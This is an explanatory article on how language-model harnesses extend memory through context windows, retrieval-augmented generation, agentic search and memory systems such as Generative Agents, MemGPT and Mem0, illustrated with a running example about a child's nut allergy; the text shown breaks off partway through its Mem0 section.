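# Extending a language model's memory with retrieval, and the risks of running it in an unattended loop

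## What a chat model can and cannot remember

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users exchange messages with a model. The model itself has no memory of the conversation, even though the product can refer back to something the user wrote an hour earlier. It starts every reply with only its weights and the text it has just received, and the amount of text it can receive is limited.

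Ordinary software can work around both facts. It can store old text and put the relevant parts back into the model's input. It can also call the model repeatedly without waiting for a person, so the work continues for hours unsupervised. Many of the problems with both techniques come from how a chat model takes in text.

### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words break into several. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word; Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words for Gemini models. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, so the same page can have different token counts on different models.

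The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, which is a single request and its reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* states that the reply counts towards the limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for a model from September 2026, with at most 922,000 for the input and 128,000 for the output.

OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a context window of roughly 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words. The leading models of late 2026 take more than a hundred times as much. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in the current range. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between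 input and output, for Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Some windows are smaller. xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) lists 500,000 for that company's flagship. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens to 50,000 lines of code or eight English novels of average length.

### Weights and context

A model can draw an answer from its weights or from the text in its input. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* uses the term parametric memory for the facts that training leaves in the weights as a by-product of learning to predict text. This memory is broad but uneven, and it ends at a cutoff date. OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra a knowledge cutoff of 18 May 2026, so information about an event in June 2026 can reach the model only through its input. The same is true of private information, such as a company's unpublished code or what a user said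 yesterday.

The second place is the context, which is the text in the current input. Google describes a test of how much a model can do with context alone. Researchers put a 500-page reference grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, into Gemini's input. Gemini then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Its weights did not change, so in a new chat without those materials it would have been no better at Kalamang than before.

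### A conversation, call by call

Engineers describe a chat model as stateless, which the newsletter *Context Windows Aren't Memory* explains as meaning that each call is independent. The impression of a continuous conversation comes from the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input and decides whether to call it again.

Suppose a user writes that her daughter is allergic to peanuts and asks for a birthday cake recipe. Her message is 40 tokens long, and the model replies with a 300-token recipe. She then asks for a shopping list in a 20-token message. The harness sends the first message and the recipe along with the new request, 360 tokens in all, and the model processes the whole text to produce a 200-token list. In a third message of 20 tokens, the user asks whether to serve satay sauce at the party. The input is now 580 tokens long and still includes the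 allergy, so the model can warn her that satay sauce usually contains peanuts.

If the harness had sent only the third message, the model would have received 20 tokens about a sauce and a party, and might well have recommended the satay. Earlier calls leave nothing in the model that it could consult. It also could not detect a change in the transcript, which is its only record of the conversation. If the harness replaced "peanuts" with "strawberries" before resending the first message, the model would base its reply on strawberries. The model's own earlier replies also come back to it as text in the input.

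Some services store a conversation so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, though the model still needs the old text as input. Google, for example, lets developers queue calls for off-peak hours. According to Google Cloud, its servers keep the record of an exchange made this way for seven days, so a later request can continue it by reference.

Suppose the same conversation continues in a toy model with a window of 1,000 tokens. The answer about satay takes 150 tokens, a fourth question and its answer take 220, and a fifth question takes 20, which brings the transcript to 970. Only 30 tokens, or about 20 words, remain for the reply, so the harness has to leave something out.

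Early chat products made the user start again. Another method, which Anthropic's *Context windows* mentions for chat interfaces, is to drop the oldest text first. In the birthday conversation, this discards the first exchange, which frees 340 tokens but removes the mention of the peanut allergy. The user may see no sign of the loss, since her first message can still be on the screen. This method selects text only by age, but people tend to state the most important conditions of a task at the start. Many harnesses now use compaction instead, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary but can also lose details.

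Few people type enough to fill a million-token context window, but the harness also adds the product's instructions, saved notes, files, search results and the output of programs. At 5,000 tokens of this material per step, the window is full after 200 steps.

### The comparison with working memory

Psychologists use the term working memory for the small store in which a person holds what the present task needs, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Anthropic applies the term to the context window, and Google likens the window to short-term memory. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) develops the comparison using the psychologist Alan Baddeley's model, in which a central executive directs attention and buffers hold the material. The language model corresponds to the executive and the context window to the buffers, and both the window and the buffers have limited capacity.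 The comparison is sound insofar as material in the window is available for immediate use and, once the window is full, new material can enter only if old material is removed.

A person can hold a handful of items in mind, while a context window holds several novels word for word, though models tend to use very long inputs less accurately than short ones. A more serious difference is that some of what passes through a person's working memory enters long-term memory without any decision to keep it. The mother in the example will know about the allergy next week, but nothing in a context window is stored in the model's weights. People also often notice that they have forgotten something, whereas when a harness silently drops text, nothing in the model's input shows that it is missing. A program, not the model, controls what enters the window, using rules that somebody wrote in advance.

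Anthropic compares a model that uses saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes he has written to himself. He reasons normally, but his knowledge is only as good as his notes, and a false one can lead him to make serious mistakes.

### Why a larger window does not settle the matter

Google argues that when a model has a long context window, giving it all the relevant material at the start is more direct than using elaborate schemes to select text. This is often sensible when the material is fixed and fits in the window, as in the Kalamang test. It works much less well for a memory that has to grow for months.

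Part of the trouble is cost, because the whole input is billed again on every call. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a nearly full window costs close to $8 before the model writes anything. If each turn adds *t* tokens to the input, then over *n* turns the harness sends *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. After 100 turns of 2,000 tokens each, the transcript is 200,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 10.1 million tokens, at a cost of about $81. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the same $8 rate for its top model.

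Caching solves much of this problem. Developers store the processed form of text the model has already read, and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for cached input and $10 per million for writing new text to the cache, which brings the input bill for the 100 turns down to about $6 if the cache lasts throughout. Cached input for Fable 5.2 costs less, at $0.20 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Price is therefore a weaker objection to long transcripts than it was, at least within one unbroken conversation. It matters more when a user comes back after a month, because the harness has to send everything afresh unless someone has paid to keep it cached. Google, for example, charges by the hour to cache uploaded files. Longer inputs also tend to delay the start of the reply.

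Even a large context window is finite. This limit matters less for conversation than it used to. Google estimates that a million tokens would hold all the text messages a person has sent in five years. The limit still matters a good deal for software that works through a company's documents, or keeps a full record of every file it opens and command it runs. Du concludes that longer windows delay the problem but cannot eliminate it.

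Even an unlimited context window would not carry anything from one session to the next. A new session begins with only the model's weights and whatever the harness puts in its input. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for weeks without stored memory. Every Monday it has to relearn the directory layout and reread the same introductory file, and it may retry the fix that crashed the build on Friday because its input contains no record of that failure.

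### What a harness can add

Any remedy has to come from the software around the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness assembles the model's input, processes its answers, keeps track of the state of the task and runs tools. A tool call is a piece of the model's output that the harness interprets as a request to run a program, for instance to search the web or edit a file. The harness runs the program and puts the result into the next input. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it choose and carry out actions over many steps. The model itself only produces output, and the harness uses that output to carry out actions such as sending an email or deleting a folder.

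A harness can add stored memory, repeated calls, or both. Stored memory is text that the harness saves outside the model and uses in later inputs. The harness usually selects the relevant parts by retrieval, which Matuschak (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented generation*, calls "more or less a workaround" for the limits of the context window. With repeated calls, the harness feeds the result of one step back to the model and asks for the next without waiting for a person. Neither feature requires the other. A chat assistant can look up last month's conversation and still wait for the user before every reply, and a program can call a model many times without saving any text. When a harness does both, a mistake that the model writes into its notes can affect its later steps before anyone has read the notes.

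## How retrieval puts stored text back in front of the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a store of text for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Most systems do this in a fixed sequence. Software cuts the stored text into short chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers, and saves the lists in an index. When a question arrives, the software converts it into a list of numbers too, finds the chunks with the most similar lists, reorders them with a more careful method, and adds the best few to the prompt.

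Suppose the mother from the birthday conversation uses the same assistant for several years, and her stored conversations reach 1,000,000 tokens. She opens a new session and asks about her daughter, "Can Mia eat the cashew curry at the school fair?" Two old messages are relevant. In the first she wrote, "Cashews are fine for her, it's only peanuts." A year later she wrote, "Mia's blood test came back positive for tree nuts, so I have to tell the school what she can't eat." Cashews are tree nuts, so the answer should be no, but the model can't reliably give that answer unless its input includes the later message.

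### Chunks, embeddings and the index

The first step splits the whole history into chunks. The example takes its settings from *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where the default chunk is 256 tokens long and shares 32 tokens with the next one. A new chunk therefore starts every 224 tokens, and a million tokens make about 4,465 chunks. The overlap increases the amount of stored text by 14%, but it ensures that any statement of up to 32 tokens, or about 24 words, appears whole in at least one chunk.

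Next, an embedding model computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents the text. This model is a separate neural network from the chat model, trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The length of the list depends on the model. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) used an OpenAI model that produces 3,072 numbers per text. At that size, the embeddings of all 4,465 chunks contain 13.7 million numbers and take up about 55 megabytes at four bytes per number.

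The index stores each embedding with the text of its chunk, because the chat model will need the text. The software does all this before anyone asks a question, and when the mother writes new messages, it only has to cut up and embed those.

### Searching by meaning and by word

When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of the same length. The software compares this list with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

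cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is a chunk's, both lists of numbers. The dot product q · d is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q, and |d| is the same for d. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when q and d point in the same direction.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The question gets (0.6, 0.8), the chunk about the blood test gets (0.8, 0.6), and a chunk about parking at the school gets (1, 0). All three have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The blood test chunk scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the parking chunk scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60. The system in *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which looks for the scientific papers behind social media posts, scales its embeddings to length 1 in advance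 so the division is unnecessary.

With 4,465 chunks, the software can compute every score and keep the 128 highest. That takes a few million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop does in a fraction of a second. Much larger stores need a shortcut, such as approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) used it to search 21 million chunks of Wikipedia in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. The method they used, hierarchical navigable small world, links each embedding to some of its close neighbours and adds sparser layers with longer links on top. A search starts in the top layer, follows links to embeddings that score better against the question, and drops down a layer when no link improves the score. It usually finds most of the nearest chunks but can miss some.

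Embeddings can blur exact details such as names, dates and product codes, so many systems also search by keyword. The standard formula, BM25, comes from search-engine research of the 1980s and 1990s. It adds up a score for every word t that the question Q shares with the chunk D:

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl))

In this formula, f(t, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |D| is the chunk's length and avgdl is the average chunk length. Akarsu and colleagues used the usual constants, k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. With these, in a chunk of average length, a word that occurs ten times counts about twice as much as a word that occurs once, so repeating a word has a limited effect on the chunk's score.

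IDF(t) is a weight that is higher for rarer words. A common version is ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1), where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word t. If "cashew" occurs in 9 of the 4,465 chunks, its weight is 6.15. If "school" occurs in 900, its weight is 1.60.

Keyword matching is literal. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) describes a search that deliberately does not reduce words to their stems. In such a search, "cashew" in the question does not match "cashews" in the mother's old message.

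A system that runs both searches has to merge two ranked lists. Adding the raw scores works badly, because BM25 has no upper limit while cosine similarity stops at 1. The biomedical question-answering system in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) brings both scores onto a common scale and takes a weighted sum, with 60% of the weight on BM25, but the result still depends on how each set of scores is spread out. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each chunk's position in each list:

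RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank(d))

The sum runs over the lists, and k is usually 60. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a worked case that fits the example. If the blood-test chunk comes third in one list and seventh in the other, it scores 1/63 + 1/67 = 0.0308. An old shopping list that mentions cashews and curry comes first in the keyword search but hundredth in the search by meaning, so it scores 1/61 + 1/160 = 0.0226. The blood test ends up ahead because both searches rank it fairly high.

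*Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) introduced the formula. In the paper's pilot and follow-up experiments, it beat two other ways of merging rankings, and the best single ranking, by 4% to 5% on average. Cormack and his colleagues chose the constant 60 in a pilot experiment and found that its exact value made little difference.

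How much fusion helps depends on the text. Akarsu and colleagues ran 23,088 questions against 7,318 financial documents and checked whether the right document was among the first five results. Embedding search succeeded for 58.7% of questions, BM25 for 64.4% and reciprocal rank fusion for 69.5%. A weighted sum with equal weights reached 72.6%, so reciprocal rank fusion, though popular and a safe default, is not always the best choice. Keyword search probably had an advantage in this test, because the makers of the benchmark had reworded the questions to include details such as the company's name and the year. People rarely give that much detail when they chat with an assistant.

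### Reranking and the prompt

In the example, the candidates come only from embedding search, as in the system whose settings the example borrows. The search returns 128 chunks containing 32,768 tokens, and most of the chunks are probably irrelevant. A reranker is a second, slower model that takes the question and one candidate together and outputs a relevance score.

The embedding model compressed each chunk before anyone asked a question, so the resulting numbers may barely reflect the detail that matters now. A reranker processes the question and a chunk together, which gives it a better chance of connecting "tree nuts" with a question about cashews. But it can't do this work in advance, so it has to run 128 times for this one question. Without the first search, it would have to run 4,465 times.

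In tests by Akarsu and colleagues, reranking brought the largest gain, raising the share of questions with the right document in the top five from 69.5% to 81.6%. But a reranker can't recover a document that the first search missed, so the number of candidates matters. In a separate comparison, giving the reranker 100 candidates instead of 50 raised the share from 82.6% to 88.8%.

The harness then keeps the 15 best chunks, which total 3,840 tokens, about 0.4% of the history. It puts them in a prompt with instructions and the mother's question, often adding the date and speaker of each message. Some systems also expand each chunk to the full messages it came from. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, the 15 chunks cost about three cents to process, compared with $8 for the whole history.

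The chat model answers from this prompt, without access to the other 4,450 chunks. It can still give a wrong answer when the prompt contains the right text. Akarsu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini, an older and fairly small model, the correct financial document for every question, and it produced the right number only 35% of the time. With the documents that fusion had found, the figure was 28%.

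### The original system and today's practice

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, gave retrieval-augmented generation its name in 2020. Their system used a generator with 400 million weights, tiny by current standards, and fetched five or ten passages for each question during training. It then calculated the probability of an answer y to a question x as a sum over the retrieved passages z:

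p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

The term p(z|x) is the weight the search gives to a passage. The term p(y|x, z) is the probability the generator assigns to the answer, given the question and only that passage.

The search takes the exponential of each passage's score and scales the results so that they add up to 1. With the toy vectors, scores of 0.96 and 0.60 become weights of 0.59 for the blood test passage and 0.41 for the parking passage. Suppose the generator gives the answer "no" a probability of 0.9 given the blood test passage and 0.1 given the parking passage. The overall probability of "no" is then 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1, or about 0.57.

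This sum let Lewis and colleagues train the search and the generator together. The sum goes up when the search puts more weight on passages that make the correct answer likely. Training on questions and answers therefore improved the search, and nobody had to mark the right passage for each question. Within the search, they adjusted only the network that embeds questions, because changing the one that embeds passages would have meant rebuilding the index repeatedly.

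The RAG system built by Lewis and colleagues answered 44.5% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a standard test, while a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval got 34.5%. In a smaller comparison, freezing the search during training lowered the score from 44.0% to 41.2%, so most of the benefit came from having retrieval at all. The system was also right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so a correct answer from a RAG system doesn't prove that it came from the retrieved text.

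Most developers today skip both the joint training and the sum, and paste the passages into an unmodified model's prompt. In *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) put one retrieved passage in front of the text a model was continuing. With plain BM25 search, a model with 6.7 billion weights predicted text as well as one with 66 billion did without retrieval.

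*RA-DIT* (2023) describes an intermediate system, which fed the model one chunk at a time to stay within the context window and combined the resulting predictions with the weighted sum. Context windows are now large enough to hold all the chunks, so the model in the example calculates p(y | x, z₁, …, z₁₅), the probability of an answer given all 15 chunks at once. It can therefore compare the old message about cashews with the later blood test, which the generator in the 2020 system could not do because it read each passage separately.

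Pasting retrieved text into the prompt also works with commercial models whose weights the developer can't change, and the developer can switch to a newer model without rebuilding the index. The drawback is that the model's wrong answers no longer help improve the search. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) also objects that models trained without retrieval often struggle to use added text. Models have improved a great deal since then, but added text can still cause problems.

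### Where each step breaks

Chunks cut by token count can start or end mid-statement. The overlap keeps a short sentence whole, but an allergist's 400-token instructions will not fit into any one chunk, and the search may find only half of them. A chunk can also lose the context that gives it meaning. One that begins with "she can't have those either" mentions neither Mia nor the nuts. Wild, Takahashi and Uraki (2026), in *RAG Deserves an Index*, point out that every time a model answers a question from raw transcripts, it has to work out who is speaking and whom "he" refers to.

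One remedy is to have a language model write a short background note for each chunk before indexing. In the tests by Akarsu and colleagues, these notes raised the success rate of embedding search by 2.8 percentage points and that of fused search by 2.2. Wild and colleagues combined background notes, both kinds of search and a reranker, and their system correctly answered 88.0% of 499 questions about broadcast interviews. Its embedding search alone reached 73.9%, and its fused search alone 75.6%. A language model graded the answers, so small differences between these systems may not mean much, but the full combination beat fused search by about 12 points, which is a large gap.

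A question can also be worded very differently from the text that answers it. The mother asks about a curry, but the message that answers her is about a blood test. A method called HyDE tries to address this by having a language model make up an answer, then searching with that answer's embedding. An answer such as "Mia is allergic to nuts and should avoid cashews" is likely to resemble the blood-test message more than the question does.

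On the financial documents, the method lowered the success rate of embedding search from 58.7% to 54.4%. Akarsu and colleagues blame invented figures that pulled the search towards the wrong documents. Running embedding search with the original question plus three rewordings raised the rate to 64.0%, a gain of more than five points. They call the benefit negligible because the result was no better than BM25, but ordinary embedding search is the closer comparison, since this method uses embedding search too.

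Some questions need more passages than the prompt has room for. Suppose the mother asks how many allergic reactions Mia has had, and the history describes twenty, months apart. Fifteen chunks can't cover them all. The reranker also scores each chunk on its own, so several of the fifteen places may go to overlapping accounts of the worst reaction. The model can count only the reactions in its input, and it may report nine without indicating that any are missing.

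Keeping more chunks helps with such questions, but it also lets in more irrelevant text. Wild and colleagues found that models' accuracy in answering from raw transcript chunks fell from 81% to 73% as the amount of text grew. In the example, a chunk about a cousin who eats cashews every day would match the question quite well. If it contains "she" but not the cousin's name, the model could easily take it to be about Mia.

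Outdated information is harder to handle because it often matches the question closely. "Cashews are fine for her" is no longer true, but it looks like a direct answer. Neither cosine similarity nor BM25 accounts for a message's age. If the old message is in the top 15 and the blood test is not, the model will probably approve the curry.

An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how strongly answers depend on the age of the stored text. They asked their system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the copy matched the date in the question, but only 4% when it searched the 2016 copy for the leaders of 2018.

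Lewis and colleagues presented it as an advantage that replacing the index updates the system without retraining. That works for an encyclopedia, but an index of someone's personal history contains both old and new statements, and often nothing marks the old ones as out of date. Putting dates in the prompt helps only if the newer statement is among the retrieved chunks. Some systems rewrite their stored memories when facts change, but this creates other problems.

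### Letting an agent run the search

The methods described so far search once, before the chat model has processed the question. An agent can instead use search as a tool, writing its own queries and deciding after each set of results whether to answer or search again. Van Duijn and colleagues call this agentic RAG in their textbook.

In the example, the agent might first search for "Mia cashew" and get the old message. It could then try "Mia allergy test" to check whether anything has changed, and find the blood test. Repeated searches also help when the agent needs one fact to find another. If the mother asks whether the clinic that tested Mia opens on Saturdays, the agent can look up the clinic's name, which isn't in her question, and then search for its opening hours. For the question about allergic reactions, the agent could go through the history month by month.

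Some systems search repeatedly but give the model less control over when to search. Ram and colleagues searched after every four tokens of output and found that more frequent searches gave better predictions. The system in *AB-RAG* (2026) writes an answer, estimates its reliability from three signals, and either stops or runs another round of retrieval within a set budget.

A second search doesn't always improve on the first. Akarsu and colleagues tested a method called corrective RAG, in which a language model judges the first five results and rewrites the question for a second search if none looks clearly relevant. The model rewrote 63% of the questions. The final success rate was 65.8%, slightly better than BM25's. But the method's first search was a fused search, which reached 69.5% without any correction, so the judging and rewriting seem to have lowered the success rate. GPT-4.1-mini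 judged the results, and a stronger model might do better.

An agent can retrieve stored text without embeddings. Bao and colleagues mention ReFind, a system that leaves chat logs unedited and lets an agent run repeated keyword searches over them, with controls for session and date. An agent can make up for some of the weaknesses of keyword search by trying related words, such as "nuts" if "cashew" finds nothing useful.

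This flexibility takes more time and money. Each search requires another call to the model and adds its results to the context. Five searches that each return 15 chunks add 19,200 tokens. Designs that work well with a single search may also lose their advantage. Wild and colleagues built an index of short, checked statements that outperformed ordinary chunks in a fixed pipeline, but they report that this advantage did not automatically carry over when an agent ran the searches.

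The agent also has to decide when it has found enough. "Cashews are fine for her, it's only peanuts" looks like a complete answer to the mother's question, so an agent that finds it first may stop searching.

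## How agents write and manage their own memory

In the allergy example, the old message about cashews and the later blood test both stay in the store, and the search has to find the right one every time. Another approach is to keep the store up to date. When the mother reports the blood test, software can replace "allergic only to peanuts" with "allergic to peanuts and tree nuts", so later searches have only one statement to find. Explicit memory systems rewrite past conversations into facts, summaries, notes or graphs, and retrieve from those. They deal with contradictions before anyone asks a question, but they rely on a model to edit the record, and the model can get an edit wrong.

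### The write, manage and read cycle

An agent with this kind of memory writes new information to a store, manages what is already there, and reads from it before acting. Du puts the cycle into two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, the agent π chooses an action aₜ based on its current input xₜ, its goals gₜ and what the reading step R retrieves from the memory Mₜ. In the second, the function U computes the next memory state from the current one, the input, the action, its result oₜ and any success signal rₜ, such as a passed test. A RAG system that searches a fixed encyclopedia needs only the first equation because its memory never changes.

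In a well-designed system, U adds text to the end of a file, merges duplicates, ranks entries by priority, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system can combine the three events into one fact, "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". That fact is easier to use than three transcripts, but it leaves out the circumstances. If all three corrections concerned invoices for one British client, the fact is too broad, and the agent will apply it everywhere.

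*Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from RAG by purpose. Memory holds information that comes from interactions and changes over time, such as a user's preferences, while RAG supplies facts from outside documents. But the two use much of the same machinery, and eleven of the twelve memory systems the paper classifies search by embedding.

### The argument that RAG is not memory

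*RAG Is Not Agent Memory* (2025), by Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, distinguishes retrieval from memory. In its example, a user writes, "Today is my birthday," and an embedding search returns old messages about birthdays. The user has also mentioned a favourite colour and a favourite film, which a friend would consider when suggesting a cake or a party. The search misses those messages because they don't resemble the new one.

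This objection is serious because a better embedding model would not remove it. Some facts are useful in many conversations even though they resemble few of them. If Mia's mother asks for picnic ideas, a search based on her message may not find the allergy. The reliable remedy is to pick out such facts beforehand and always keep them in the model's input.

Letta also objects that RAG gives the model a single attempt. It compares this to tearing up a novel, giving students the ten scraps that best match the book report instructions, and asking them to write the report. Some tasks require understanding the whole text, which a few passages can't provide.

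Both complaints apply to a single search that uses the user's own words as the query. With agentic RAG, an agent that reads about a birthday can search for the user's favourite things. Letta also uses the name "agentic RAG" for its own remedy, in which the model reads the book five pages at a time and keeps updating a summary. The argument therefore counts against one way of using retrieval, but doesn't rule out using stored text plus a search as memory. It does show that something has to prompt the agent to search.

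Writing memories in advance is difficult because the model has to decide what is worth remembering before it has seen what comes next, according to Anthropic's engineering blog. A system that keeps the raw history can delay that decision until it has the question.

### Scoring memories and drawing conclusions from them

An influential early design kept everything and concentrated on choosing well. Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a simulated town with 25 characters controlled by an early version of ChatGPT. The harness stored each character's observations as sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty", in a list called the memory stream. When a character had to act, the harness scored every memory and put the best ones into the prompt:

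score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the harness stores the memory. It rated cleaning up a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the harness last retrieved the memory, so it halves in about six days. The harness then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The formula weights each term, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

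The score can correct a mistake that similarity alone would make on the question about the cashew curry. Suppose the cosine similarities in the store run from 0.20 to 0.90, the importance ratings from 1 to 10, and recency from 0 to 1. The old message about cashews has a similarity of 0.90 and an importance rating of 4, and the harness last retrieved it ten days ago. The blood test has a similarity of 0.76 and an importance rating of 8, and the harness last retrieved it 60 hours ago.

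| Stored message | Relevance | Importance | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cashews are fine for her" | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Blood test positive for tree nuts | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 2.32 |

The blood test scores higher. But recency depends on when the harness last retrieved a message, so it makes no difference that the mother wrote about the blood test a year later. Suppose a question about biscuits brought up the old message ten hours ago, and the blood test has not come up for ten days. The old message then scores 2.28 and the blood test 1.88, so the outdated message ranks higher. If the harness often retrieves a false memory, its recency score stays high. The decay also suits a game that covers a few days better than a history of several years, since recency falls to 0.03 after a month without retrieval.

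Raw observations did not help the characters generalise. When a student called Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he picked his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang because they met most often, although they only ever passed each other in the corridor. Park and colleagues therefore added a step called reflection, which runs whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day.

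The harness gives the model the 100 latest memories and asks for three high-level questions they could answer. It then searches the stream with each question and asks the model for conclusions, along with the numbers of the memories that support them. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The harness adds each conclusion to the stream with pointers to its evidence, and later reflections can draw on it. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

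This design deletes none of the observations, and a person can follow the pointers to check a conclusion against the observations behind it. The distortion comes from mixing conclusions with observations. A wrong conclusion about Klaus can take the place of a real observation in the prompt, and the model can base further conclusions on it.

Park and colleagues also give an example of what happens without the originals. They condensed all the experiences of a café worker called Isabella into a summary and asked what she was passionate about. The answer was mostly about collaborations and keeping the café tidy. With retrieval from the full stream, the answer included making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

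### A context window run like a computer's memory

In the simulated town, fixed rules determined what entered the prompt. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gave much of that job to the model. The idea comes from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than the computer has by moving blocks of data, called pages, between fast main memory and the disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as main memory and external databases serve as the disk.

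The window has three sections. The first holds fixed instructions that explain the memory system to the model. The second, the working context, is a small block of key facts that the model can edit. The third is a queue of recent messages, with a summary of older ones at the front. Outside the window, recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage keeps any other text the model saves.

When the input passes 70% of the context window, or about 5,700 tokens for the original GPT-4, the harness inserts a warning that it will soon have to remove messages. The model can then call a function that copies a fact such as "daughter allergic to peanuts" into the working context. Once the window is full, the harness removes old messages, for instance half a window's worth, and has the model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.

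To retrieve text, the model calls a search function. The harness adds the results to the queue one page at a time, so a long list can't overflow the window. The model can also have the harness call it again immediately, which lets it go through several pages of results before answering the user.

Unlike an operating system, MemGPT has no signal that needed information is missing from the window. When a program needs a page that is not in main memory, the processor detects this and the operating system fetches the exact page. In MemGPT, the model has to decide whether to search. If the message about the allergy has left the window and the mother asks about satay, a summary that mentions only "plans for a birthday party" gives the model little reason to search.

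Details tend to disappear from the summary because the model writes each new version partly from the last one, which Du calls summarization drift. The full messages remain in recall storage, and searching them makes the model's answers much more accurate. In a test by Packer and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1% of questions about earlier chats from a summary and 92.5% with MemGPT. Packer and Wooders later founded Letta, which argues against plain RAG on similar grounds.

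### One new fact in Mem0

MemGPT leaves the timing of memory edits to the model. Mem0 instead extracts facts after every exchange and then fits them into its store (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025, *Mem0*). The company that developed Mem0 sells it as a product.

Suppose a user writes, "I moved from Leeds to York." The harness gives a model this message and its neighbour in the conversation, along with the ten messages before them and a running summary of the whole history. It asks for the facts worth keeping, and the model returns "Lives in York, moved from Leeds". The harness then computes an embedding of this fact and finds the ten most similar memories in the store. They include "Lives in Leeds" and "Sees a dentist in Leeds". In the update step, the model compares the new fact with these ten and picks from four operations:

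- ADD creates a new memory. This is right if the store has nothing equivalent.
- UPDATE adds to an existing memory. If the store already had "Lives in York", the model could extend it to "Lives in York, moved there from Leeds".
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP, short for "no operation", ignores the new fact. This is right if the store already records the move.

After a user moves from Leeds to York, the stored entry "Lives in Leeds" is false. The model could DELETE it and ADD "Lives in York", or UPDATE it to "Lives in York, previously Leeds". If the store ends up with only "Lives in York", the model can no longer look up where the user used to live. If the model only uses ADD, the store contains two home towns.

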